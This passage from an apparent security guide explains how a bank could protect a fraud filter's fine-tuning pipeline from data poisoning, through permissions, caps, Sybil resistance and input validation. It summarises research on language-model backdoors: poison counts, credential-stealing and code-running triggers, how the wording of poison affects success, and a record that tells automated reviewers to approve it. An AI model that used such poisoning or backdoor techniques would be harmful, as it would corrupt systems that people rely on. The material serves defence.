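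Job descriptions alone do not separate the permissions to submit data, approve it and start training. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security duties among eight roles, including a data engineer who manages the data pipeline and an MLOps engineer who oversees machine-learning operations and assets across teams. In a small company one person may hold several of these roles and could easily collect all three permissions. The bank therefore has to check which permissions each account actually holds. It should also require two people to change them, because otherwise an administrator who can grant roles can quickly become an approver.

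An approval must apply only to the exact contents the approver saw. Otherwise, a contractor could change a label after it was approved. With the approval, the bank can store a hash of each record (a short code calculated from its contents). The snapshot builder recalculates the hash and leaves out any record that has changed.

The training job needs only read access, and only to approved snapshots. Training code changes often and uses software from many outside developers, which makes the job a likely entry point for an intruder. If the job could also write training data, an intruder could poison later snapshots as well as the current model.

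Separating these duties stops a hostile customer from approving her own records. It also makes a stolen approver's credential less useful, but a fraudster who has one can easily open a customer account to submit records, so the bank might require a second approver for large or unusual batches. Separation does not stop an approver from approving poisoned records by mistake. Reading all 100,000 records at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, so in practice the approver will read only a sample of each batch before approving it. If a batch of that size contained 100 poisoned records, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time, and the approver might not recognise any that did appear in the sample.

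The bank can let a program approve any records that don't need a human decision. Anyone who can edit the program's approval rules can then effectively approve records, so the bank should protect those rules as carefully as it protects the power to approve records.

### Ways around the API

These permissions apply only to requests that pass through the API. A training snapshot is a set of files, usually in cloud storage, and anyone with write access to that storage can change a label without using the API. A data scientist's notebook, an interactive document for running code, often has that access. Someone who can edit the settings of the job scheduler, which controls when training runs and on which data, can also bypass the API by directing a training job to a different folder.

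*Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins of IBM X-Force Red, describes how such routes connect. Its scenarios come from attacks the team simulated for clients on their own systems. In one, the attackers took over a data scientist's workstation and used credentials they found there to open a notebook, which contained a password for a separate model-tracking system. In another, they found a code repository's access token on a shared drive and altered a file in a training project. When the company's training system fetched and ran the new version, the attackers gained control of the machine.

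Hawkins says that machines of this kind often hold credentials for other parts of the training system or for the company's central data stores, and sometimes hold training data. An attacker could then edit records, although his exercises concentrated on stealing models and replacing them with altered ones. To replace a model on Amazon's SageMaker platform, the attackers needed write access to the underlying storage but only read access to SageMaker, so an administrator who reviewed only the SageMaker permissions would have seen a read-only account.

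The exercises show that these paths exist in real companies, but they cannot show how often criminals use them. Every scenario also starts with a valid credential, so the protections against credential theft apply here too.

In September 2023, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that Microsoft AI researchers had published a link on GitHub for downloading open-source image-recognition models. The link contained a token that gave full control of an entire Azure storage account, instead of read-only access to the models, and required no login. Anyone with the link could have overwritten the models that other people were downloading. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The link had been on GitHub since 2020, and Microsoft revoked the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it to the company. Wiz did not report any tampering.

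The researchers needed to share certain files for reading, but the token gave access to more data than those files and allowed more than reading. It also did not identify who was using it, so every visitor would have used the same token.

The intruders in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used stolen cloud credentials, so limiting what ordinary contributors may edit would not have kept them out of its internal datasets.

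The bank can close most of these paths by applying the same permissions to the storage. Only the ingestion API should be able to write to the quarantine store, and data scientists who want to experiment can work on copies. Changes to the training code or the scheduler's settings need a second person's approval, just as changes to the data do. Before each run, a program outside the training job can compare the snapshot's hash with the one the snapshot builder recorded. If the training code performed this check, an intruder who controlled the code could remove it.

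AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* advises recording who changed training data, what they changed and when. Both the API and the storage service have to keep this log, because the API's log won't include edits that someone makes directly to stored files.

### Learning from open traffic: the WAPP experiment

Some systems learn from traffic that anyone can send. *WAPP* (2026), a study by researchers at the security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, tested a web application firewall that does this. Web application firewalls inspect requests before they reach a website and usually block patterns known from earlier attacks. This one instead learns from live traffic what normal values look like in each field and writes rules that block everything else. Every visitor therefore contributes training data, and an attacker can try to teach the firewall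 that malicious input is normal.

The main test used the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website. The researchers trained the system on 990 harmless records plus varying numbers of poisoned ones, which they presented as requests the existing firewall had already let through. They then sent ten malicious inputs to see how many the learned rules would admit. Their score combined the share of attacks admitted and the share of rules that admitted at least one attack.

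| Poisoned share of training records | Approximate number of poisoned records | Attacks admitted | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Resilient |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% on average | Degraded |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% on average | Broken |
| 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% | 10 to 110 | 100% | Broken |

The record counts are calculated from the shares and the 990 harmless records, and each average covers three runs. In a smaller pilot test, the poisoned rules still accepted every legitimate username, so no user complaints would have alerted the operator. A comment field on another test site accepted three of the ten attacks even without poisoning, because ordinary comments and malicious inputs use much of the same punctuation.

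The researchers then tested whether the system could filter out untrustworthy observations without a clean dataset to start from. They used 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records and seven signals of trust:

- whether the existing firewall had flagged the request, with a ban on sources flagged repeatedly
- whether the website had answered the request successfully
- whether at least 50 internet addresses had used the endpoint
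- whether the endpoint had at least 50 observations
- whether the observations covered at least 12 hours
- whether one address had sent more than 30 records
- whether a special character appeared in at least 90 per cent of a field's values, without which the rule would not permit it

With all seven, resilience (one minus the combined failure score) rose from 53 to 90 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for an older method of profiling web requests. The share of attacks admitted fell from 35 to 9 per cent.

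The 90 per cent character threshold contributed most. It was the only signal whose removal from the full set reduced resilience, which fell to 77 per cent. The limit on records from one address contributed nothing in these tests. Forty of the 116 poisoned records passed the filter and remained in the training data, but the threshold restricted what they could change in the rules. Even an attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours could not get a chosen character into more than half of a field's values, so the rules still excluded it. The researchers caution that other adaptive attacks might succeed.

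Much of this protection came from rules strict enough to block legitimate users too. When the researchers repeated the first test with the default filter, the rules blocked every attack at every poisoning level, but they also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments. In a further test with 43 usernames, lowering the threshold to 10 per cent ended the false alarms, and the rules still blocked all 13 attacks. However, the filtering comparison on poisoned data covered only thresholds from 70 to 95 per cent, and at 10 per cent an attacker would need to supply far fewer records to make a character acceptable.

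*WAPP* also separates learning rules from enforcing them, much as the bank separates submission from approval. New rules first run without blocking anything, and an operator decides whether to enforce them. The operator can use a confidence score, but it mainly measures how much evidence supports a rule. One high-scoring rule blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames.

The study covered a few controlled test applications with generated traffic, and its poisoning thresholds do not transfer to a language model. The firewall learns strict rules about permitted characters, so a couple of odd records can change what it admits. Fine-tuning adjusts a model on all its records together, and the effect of a few poisoned ones depends on the model, the task and the attack. It is also unclear how the percentages apply to larger datasets, because 0.2 per cent was two records in the experiment but would be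 200 in the bank's snapshot.

Limiting what any one record can change is more likely to help the bank, since it does not depend on recognising the poisoned records. The character threshold would be of little use because the bank's filter learns from free text, where a scam and a genuine payment notice can contain the same characters.

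## How many poisoned records are enough, and can rate limits keep them out?

Permissions can stop a fraudster from changing other customers' records, but he can still submit poisoned records of his own. How strictly the bank must limit each sender depends on how many poisoned records it takes to change the model. Researchers used to express this number as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which implied that attackers needed more poisoned records as datasets grew. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for many backdoors, the number of poisoned records in a training snapshot (the poison count) matters far more than their share.

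### Evidence for counting records

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each combination of model size and data amount, and ran each version three times with different random seeds.

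A poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200. The effect was similar across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

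Hillel and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments with user votes. They suggest it occurs because every poisoned record pushes the model towards the same behaviour, while most clean records concern something else and do little to push it back. A clean record about parcel fees, for example, doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution from their larger datasets.

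The bank fine-tunes an existing model, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same study are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning API to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. This backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records to pass an 80 per cent success rate, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. A formula fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned records needed by only about five, although the researchers caution that many other formulas would fit as well.

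The number of poisoned records needed still depends on how the model is trained. In the German experiment, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each record can change the model.

These were simple backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether they would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some faded under further clean training. When the researchers put the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean records, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In another test, they trained GPT-3.5 models poisoned with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples reduced the success rate to below 30 per cent.

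The bank should not expect the same help, because its customers' records enter the last stage of training, mixed with clean ones, and the filter goes into service straight afterwards. The German test also used corrections aimed at the planted behaviour, whereas the bank would not know what a fraudster had planted.

### Challenges and replications in 2026

Later experiments support the emphasis on the poison count but put the necessary number anywhere from about 15 to well over 1,000.

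*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model that can run commands on a user's computer, using a backdoor designed to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Its 161 training runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90 per cent of the time, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Backdoors that reliable became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

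Near the threshold, the random seed affected how well the backdoors worked. In four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, differing only in their seeds, the backdoors worked between 23 and 99.7 per cent of the time.

The same method, which trains a small set of added parameters (an adapter) and leaves the original model unchanged, has also worked with far fewer poisoned records. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90 per cent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in a model with 7 billion. One adapter backdoor can therefore require dozens of times as many poisoned records as another.

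*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the figure of 250. Its experiments poisoned only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then put the models through clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model download and run an attacker's program, which is more complicated than producing gibberish. It did not appear after post-training in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents.

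Larger amounts of poison did survive. In one test, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10 per cent, and cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

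This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the documents were also much shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much poisoned text. The runs also do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of backdoor. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 21 per cent in the middle-sized model and less than 1 per cent in both the smaller and the larger one. Each figure came from a single run, which can be misleading, as the earlier spread between seeds shows.

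The wording of the poison also affected the result. At the same 0.1 per cent, the result with the file-path trigger was 93 per cent for documents that stated the backdoor's rule as a fact, but 3 per cent for sample conversations that demonstrated it. A skilled attacker may therefore need far fewer records than an unskilled one.

How well a backdoor works can also vary between models in ways that size does not explain. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors that cause misclassification, the kind a fraudster would want. They worked almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and worked well at 7 billion, 12 billion and 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B they worked only 2 to 15 per cent of the time, yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that switched off refusals.

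For the bank, 250 is an illustrative number, not a safe limit. The bank could get a better estimate by planting different numbers of harmless triggers in copies of its own data, then training test models on each copy with several random seeds. Even then, an attacker with better-written records might succeed with fewer.

### Outnumbering the poison with clean data

Official guidance from shortly before these experiments recommends dilution. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and five other security agencies published in May 2025, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. It says this works provided that there are few poisoned samples. One method it mentions is data augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing records.

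Diluting poisoned records with clean ones can help against an attacker who wants to reduce the filter's overall accuracy. If 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 records have wrong labels, adding 100,000 correctly labelled records cuts the share of errors from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Many of the new messages will resemble the mislabelled ones but have the correct labels.

Records that contradict the poison may also help against a targeted attack. If a fraudster wants the filter to pass messages that imitate a certain charity, the bank can add correctly labelled scams that imitate it. A backdoor is harder to contradict because the bank would need correctly labelled messages that contain the trigger, which it cannot write without knowing the trigger. Unrelated messages did little to stop backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

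Adding clean data to a heavily poisoned dataset can even help an attacker, because it might leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also fired on ordinary requests, where a tester could notice them. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoors fired on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests.

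Augmentation could also turn 100 poisoned records into 400 if the bank makes three altered copies of every record without knowing which are poisoned.

### Rate limits

If 250 records can be enough, an attacker's main problem may be getting them into the dataset at all. When announcing the results of the study of 72 models, the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers worked on it, argued that the findings were more useful to defenders than to attackers, because access to the training data had always limited attackers more than the exact number of examples. It added that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

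An ingestion API removes much of that difficulty, since it exists to bring senders' records into training. The bank has to restore some of it by limiting how much each sender can contribute.

APIs commonly limit requests with an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with access tokens or tokens of text. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and refills at a steady rate, r. Every request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the API rejects the request and the sender has to wait. The most requests an account can make in a period of length t is therefore

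b + r × t

Suppose the bank gives each customer a bucket of 10 tokens and adds one token an hour. A customer who comes home from holiday and reports 12 scam messages at once will have 10 accepted, and she can send the other two over the next two hours. Over a 30-day month, this limit allows 10 + 720 = 730 reports from one account. Accounts can also send reports at the same time, so 25 accounts with full buckets could send 250 reports in the first minute.

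A limit on requests may not limit records, because the partner could upload its 10,000 monthly records in one file and use only one token. The API can instead deduct one token per record. It should also restrict the length of each record, or a sender could pack many poisoned examples into one long record, as Anthropic described with the web page.

Rate limits are still useful against a credential thief. If the partner normally sends 333 records a day, a limit slightly above that stops a thief with the partner's key from sending a million overnight and gives the bank time to notice. However, at the partner's normal rate, the thief could send 250 records in only about 18 hours. The bank cannot set the limit low enough to prevent this without also blocking the partner.

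### Contribution caps

A contribution cap limits how many records from one sender may enter a training snapshot. The snapshot builder applies the cap when it selects records, so it works however quickly or slowly the sender submitted them. With a cap of three, a customer can make all 730 reports, and the bank can use them to warn other customers or block a phone number, but the model will train on at most three.

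The bank should express the cap as a number of records rather than a percentage. In a snapshot of 100,000 records, a cap of 1 per cent would allow 1,000 from one sender, four times the illustrative 250. That cap would not affect an average contractor, who legitimately supplies 600. If the snapshot grew to a million records, the same cap would allow 10,000, although the fine-tuning experiments suggest that an attacker would need hardly any more poisoned records than before.

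Fixed caps also make the bank lose genuine data. Customers average three reports each, but if half of them send one and the other half send five, a cap of three keeps only 40,000 of the 60,000 reports. The discarded reports all come from the customers who report the most scams.

Contractors are harder to cap. A limit of 100 labels each would leave only 5,000 of their 30,000 labels, and three colluding contractors could still supply 300 poisoned ones. The same cap would discard 99 per cent of the partner's feed. A contribution cap is most useful for the customers, who are numerous and each supply little. The bank has to rely on other checks for the contractors and the partner.

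Lower sample weights are a possible compromise for large sources. The bank could keep all the partner's records but give each one a tenth of the usual weight, so that each moves the model less. This might also raise the number of poisoned records an attacker needs, since poisoning took more records at lower learning rates. The bank would have to test this, because it is an inference from a related experiment.

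### The number of accounts an attacker needs

A cap on each account makes an attacker use more accounts. Suppose the attacker controls k accounts, the bank selects at most c records from each, and a fraction s of the selected records reaches training, for example because filters reject the rest. The expected number of poisoned records in the snapshot is k × c × s. To reach the necessary poison count, N, the attacker needs

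k × c × s ≥ N, and therefore k ≥ N / (s × c)

With N = 250 and a cap of three, the attacker needs 84 accounts if every record gets through, which is 0.4 per cent of the bank's 20,000 customer accounts. If only one record in ten gets through, the attacker needs 834 accounts, or 4.2 per cent.

The table applies the formula to several other counts from the experiments, again with a cap of three. Those experiments used different models and attacks, so the rows show how the answer varies but do not predict what would happen at the bank.

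| Experiment behind the poison count | N | Accounts if all records get through | Accounts if one in ten gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| German replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, upper end of the range | 90 | 30 | 300 |
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 | 84 | 834 |
| Credential-stealing backdoor | 1,000 | 334 | 3,334 |

The filters increase the number of accounts an attacker needs only if the bank selects records before it checks them. Suppose the bank instead checked every record and then took up to three approved ones from each account. An attacker whose records passed one time in ten could submit 100 from each account and expect about ten to pass, more than enough to fill the quota. The number of accounts needed would fall from 834 to 84. To avoid this, the bank can choose three records from each account at random, check only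 those, and not replace any that fail. An honest customer then loses part of her quota whenever a filter rejects a genuine record.

The cap also weakens over time if each monthly snapshot includes all the records from earlier months. Three records a month would become 36 in a year, and an attacker could reach 250 with seven accounts. In that case, the bank should count all of an account's records in the snapshot toward the cap, including those from earlier months.

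### Sybil attacks

The formula is useful only if accounts are hard to obtain. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur argued that in a system of strangers with no trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant can practically always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

One proposed defence is to make each participant prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computing puzzle. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. Unless the system tests everyone at the same moment, the attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzle for any number of names, one after another.

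A bank can act as the trusted authority for its own customers because it already has to check who they are. This identity proofing gives it some protection that a free chatbot with an email sign-up lacks. Suppose, using invented prices, that a working email account costs an attacker 10 pence and a bank account in somebody else's name costs £100. The attacker would then pay £8.40 for 84 email accounts but £8,400 for 84 bank accounts, so a cap that suits a bank might do almost nothing for a chatbot.

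A service that doesn't check identity documents can still make it harder for an attacker to use many accounts by requiring a phone number or a small payment, or by excluding new accounts from training until they have been in normal use for several months. The bank could accept training records only from accounts with regular salary payments or household bills. An attacker would then have to maintain each account for months before using it. The waiting period also gives the bank time to find and close accounts that one person appears to control.

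Attackers can avoid these costs by stealing or renting real accounts. A stolen account has a verified owner and a long history, so it passes every check on new accounts. Methods that protect credentials, such as phishing-resistant login, therefore also support the cap by making accounts harder to steal.

The bank can also group accounts that seem related, such as those that share a device or a payment card, and cap each group as a whole. This makes fake accounts less useful but may penalise a family that shares a tablet. Internet addresses are weaker evidence that accounts are related, because a large office can share one address and an attacker can rent many. In the *WAPP* firewall tests, a limit on records from one address made no measurable difference.

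Some poisoning campaigns don't need fake accounts. After users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages in 2016, the company blamed a coordinated attack by some of them. If 84 real customers each agreed to submit three poisoned reports, their accounts would pass every identity check and none would exceed the cap.

### Poisoning through user feedback

A feedback channel is an obvious place to attempt poisoning because it accepts opinions from almost anyone. Spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter by falsely reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Such campaigns were large enough for an operator to notice, but later work with language models suggests that far fewer votes can be enough to poison a model.

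In the coin-flip attack by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker relies on the model to produce the falsehood, but this is only a small obstacle. GPT-5 produced it in 43 per cent of trials, and the two smaller models in the study produced it in 47 and 68 per cent. When a model gives the true statement instead, the attacker can still use the interaction by voting against it.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 feedback records, 200 of them from the attacker. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in multiple-choice trials from 5 to 51 per cent. The rate reached 65 per cent when the attacker added the question that later users would ask. In an experiment with fake financial news, 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per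 cent without them. At three votes per account, an attacker would need 34 accounts to supply those 100 records.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. At the usual amounts of poison, the model relied on its earlier training and did not repeat the false claims. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, it repeated them in only 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned records among 2,000, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60 per cent of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. The researchers suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

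A fraud filter chooses between two labels, so its task is closer to the multiple-choice tests than to writing an answer. The bank's customers also have more control than the users in this study, because they supply the message as well as the feedback on it. The NSA advises holding user feedback to the same security standards as other training data. If the bank did this, a customer's tap on "legitimate" would go through quarantine and count towards her cap, just like a full report.

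## What can input validation catch?

Unlike contribution caps, input validation examines what the records contain. It catches broken records and careless attacks well, but it is much weaker against a careful attacker, who can make poisoned records resemble normal data.

A program can check a record's size in microseconds, while a trial retraining may take hours on a powerful machine. The bank therefore runs the fastest checks first, which leaves fewer records for the slower ones. The table lists eight checks, roughly in order of how long they take.

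| Check | Accepted | Rejected or held for review |
|---|---|---|
| Format, type and size | A 140-character message with the opinion "fraudulent" | A "message" of three million characters |
| Allowed values and cross-field rules | A report on 4 May of a message received on 3 May | A report on 4 May of a message received on 9 May |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | A customer's first report of a parcel-fee scam | The same customer's report of the same text with a different fee |
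| Label agreement | A scam that the contractor and a trusted reviewer both label "fraudulent" | A scam that only the reviewer labels "fraudulent" |
| Comparison with past batches | A day's 2,000 reports, of which 415 say "legitimate" | A day's 2,000 reports, of which 520 say "legitimate" |
| Outlier detection | A payment reminder worded like many others | A cookery recipe labelled "legitimate" |
| Content classifier | An ordinary delivery notice | A message that tells automated reviewers to approve it |
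| Trial retraining | A batch that moves a test model's accuracy from 94.0 to 94.1 per cent | A batch that moves it from 94.0 to 92.5 per cent |

### Format, type and size

The API checks each submitted record against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type and maximum size of each. This check does little to stop poisoning, but it helps protect the ingestion service.

Some file formats can carry commands as well as data, and Python's pickle format is the best-known example in machine learning. Loading a pickle file can run any code its author put inside, so an attacker could take over the bank's server before it checks any records. The bank should accept only plain data formats such as JSON or comma-separated text, and it should confirm the format from the file's contents because anyone can change a file's name. It should also limit the expanded size of compressed files, since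 a few kilobytes can unpack into many gigabytes.

Even a plain format needs software to read it, and that software may have flaws. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used a malicious dataset to exploit such flaws. The bank can limit the damage by reading files in an isolated process that has no credentials, no network access and a fixed allowance of memory and time.

Submitted web addresses create another risk. Suppose customers can send a link to a screenshot, and the bank's server fetches the image. An attacker could instead submit the address of an internal system, which the server would contact from inside the bank's network. This attack is called server-side request forgery. On many cloud platforms, one internal address supplies the server's credentials.

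The simplest protection is to accept uploaded images and refuse links. If the bank must fetch links, a separate program with no access to internal systems should do it. The program should look up the link's IP address, refuse private addresses, connect to the exact address it checked, and repeat the check after every redirect. The bank should then store the image it fetched, because the link's owner could replace the image after validation.

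### Allowed values and cross-field rules

A value can have the right type and still be impossible, so the bank might restrict a label to "fraudulent" or "legitimate" and a date to the past. Cross-field rules compare values from different fields. For example, comparing timestamps can show that a contractor submitted a label 0.4 seconds after opening a long message, and so probably did not read it.

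Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from 2018, made such checks routine in machine learning. It drafts a schema from existing data, engineers correct the draft, and the library then reports missing fields, unexpected values and shifts between batches. It was mainly a tool for finding faults in data pipelines. If the existing data is already poisoned, a schema drafted from it may permit more poisoned data. The attack on the *WAPP* firewall worked this way.

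### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing hashes. The NSA guidance warns that near-duplicates, which differ in formatting, abbreviations or errors, take more work. One common method splits each text into short overlapping runs of words and calculates

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ distinct runs found in either

"Pay £1.99 to release your parcel" and "Pay £2.49 to release your parcel" each contain five pairs of neighbouring words. They share three of the seven distinct pairs, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. If the bank first replaces every amount with the same placeholder, the similarity rises to 1.

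Scammers send messages in bulk, so 500 honest customers may report the same one. The bank can keep a single copy for training and record how many customers called it fraudulent and how many called it legitimate. If 480 call it fraudulent and 20 call it legitimate, a contractor can decide on the label. Keeping a single copy prevents an attacker from gaining influence by repetition alone, but it doesn't stop poisoned records that differ in wording.

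### Agreement with trusted reviewers

The bank can ask trusted reviewers to relabel a random sample of each contractor's work. This quickly exposes a contractor who labels carelessly, but it is less likely to expose one who deliberately mislabels only the messages that imitate one particular charity.

Such a contractor might see six of those messages among 600 and mark all six "legitimate". He would still agree with a perfect reviewer on 99 per cent of the messages. A reviewer who relabels 30 randomly chosen messages from the 600 has about a 73 per cent chance of missing all six. The bank is more likely to find the errors if it sends every message that imitates a well-known organisation to a second contractor.

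Reviewers struggle more to spot poisoned examples when the labels are correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86 per cent of the poisoned examples that had altered contents but correct labels.

### Comparing a batch with past data

A distribution test asks whether a batch differs from earlier data by more than chance would explain. Suppose that 20 per cent of customers' reports normally say "legitimate", and the bank receives 2,000 reports a day. It would expect 400 such opinions. To measure how unusual a day is, it calculates

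z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the usual share, p̂ is the share in the new batch and n is the number of reports in the batch. The bottom of the fraction is the typical random variation, here about 0.9 percentage points. A day with 415 "legitimate" opinions gives a z of 0.8, which is unremarkable. A day with 520 gives 6.7, far beyond a common alarm level of 3.

The formula is valid only if reports are independent, but a new scam can prompt hundreds of customers to send similar reports on the same day. The bank should therefore set its alarm level from the variation it has seen on past days. It can run the same test on message lengths, topics and individual senders. Each extra test gives it another chance to notice an attack but can also raise false alarms.

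### Outlier detection

Outlier detection looks for individual records that differ from the rest. A program converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar content have similar lists. It then measures each record's distance from the centre of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and flags the most distant ones.

In their 2017 work on certified defences, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang removed records that lay too far from the rest of their class, then calculated an upper limit on how much the remaining poison could increase a simple classifier's average error. This guarantee depended on assumptions about the data and did not cover attacks that harm only a few chosen messages. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) showed that attackers could defeat common filters of this type. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of poisoned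 malware detectors, included the same kind of distance filter among the six defences it tested. The filters removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, but all six defences gave only limited protection because the poisoned files looked much like normal ones.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that honest records can also be outliers. The records the bank most needs to train on, the first reports of a new scam, will differ from everything it has seen.

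Sometimes poisoned records are unusually close to other records. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) tests four defences against an attack whose poisoned images cluster tightly near the centre of the class they imitate. A search for distant points would miss these images, so the defences flag images that are unusually close to their neighbours or to the centre of the other class. Two of the four made no errors on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). However, poison made up 20 per cent of the data, the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best, and no attacker tried to avoid the filters.

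### Content classifiers

A content classifier is a model that sorts submissions into acceptable and unacceptable. The bank could train one on poisoned records it has already found, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* warns that future poisoned records need not resemble them. The bank could also run each new message through its current fraud filter and hold any record where the filter's label differs from the sender's. This would also hold the corrections the bank most wants, where a customer has spotted the filter's mistake. If an earlier attack has poisoned the filter, its label may match the attacker's.

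A large language model can act as a more general judge. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested this on a mathematics dataset with 5,040 clean records and 100 poisoned ones meant to make the trained model reveal other users' questions. The judge assessed each record's relevance, safety and respect for privacy. It found only about 4 per cent of the poisoned records, and fewer than 2 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned, so it did no better than choosing at random. The poisoned records were ordinary questions and answers with nothing offensive in them.

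The same study tested three anomaly detectors for text. The best one found 39 per cent of the poisoned records when applied only to the answers, and 37 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned. It found none when applied only to the questions.

### Trial retraining

The most expensive check measures what a batch does to a model. Researchers developed the standard version, called reject on negative impact, to protect spam filters. It needs two trusted sets of data, T for training and H for testing:

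1. Train a model on T and measure its accuracy on H.
2. Add the new batch, B, to T, train another model in the same way, and measure its accuracy on H.
3. Calculate impact = accuracy with T alone − accuracy with T and B.
4. Reject the batch if the impact exceeds a threshold.

If H contains 5,000 messages and a contractor's batch lowers accuracy from 94.0 to 92.5 per cent, the model trained with the batch makes 75 more mistakes than the model trained without it, and the bank holds the batch. The threshold for holding a batch must allow for harmless variation. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), the original method sets it from the average negative effect of individual training records. The bank should also repeat each run with different random seeds.

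The original method tests records one at a time. If each run lasted a minute, testing 100,000 records would take the bank about 69 days. Testing them in 100 batches of 1,000 would take less than two hours, but if a batch failed, the bank would not know which records caused the problem.

Trusted data also takes a lot of work to collect. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that a defender with enough of it could train on that data alone and avoid the poisoning problem. The bank cannot easily do this, because scams change and its staff cannot verify enough new messages each month. A few thousand trusted messages would still be enough for some useful tests.

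More seriously, the test detects only harm that shows up in H, so it misses a backdoor if no message in H contains the trigger. A targeted version of the method measures the effect on particular messages instead of overall accuracy, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that this requires the defender to know which messages the attacker wants to affect. The bank can guess some likely targets, such as messages that imitate its own notices or those of a large charity, and keep a separate test set for each.

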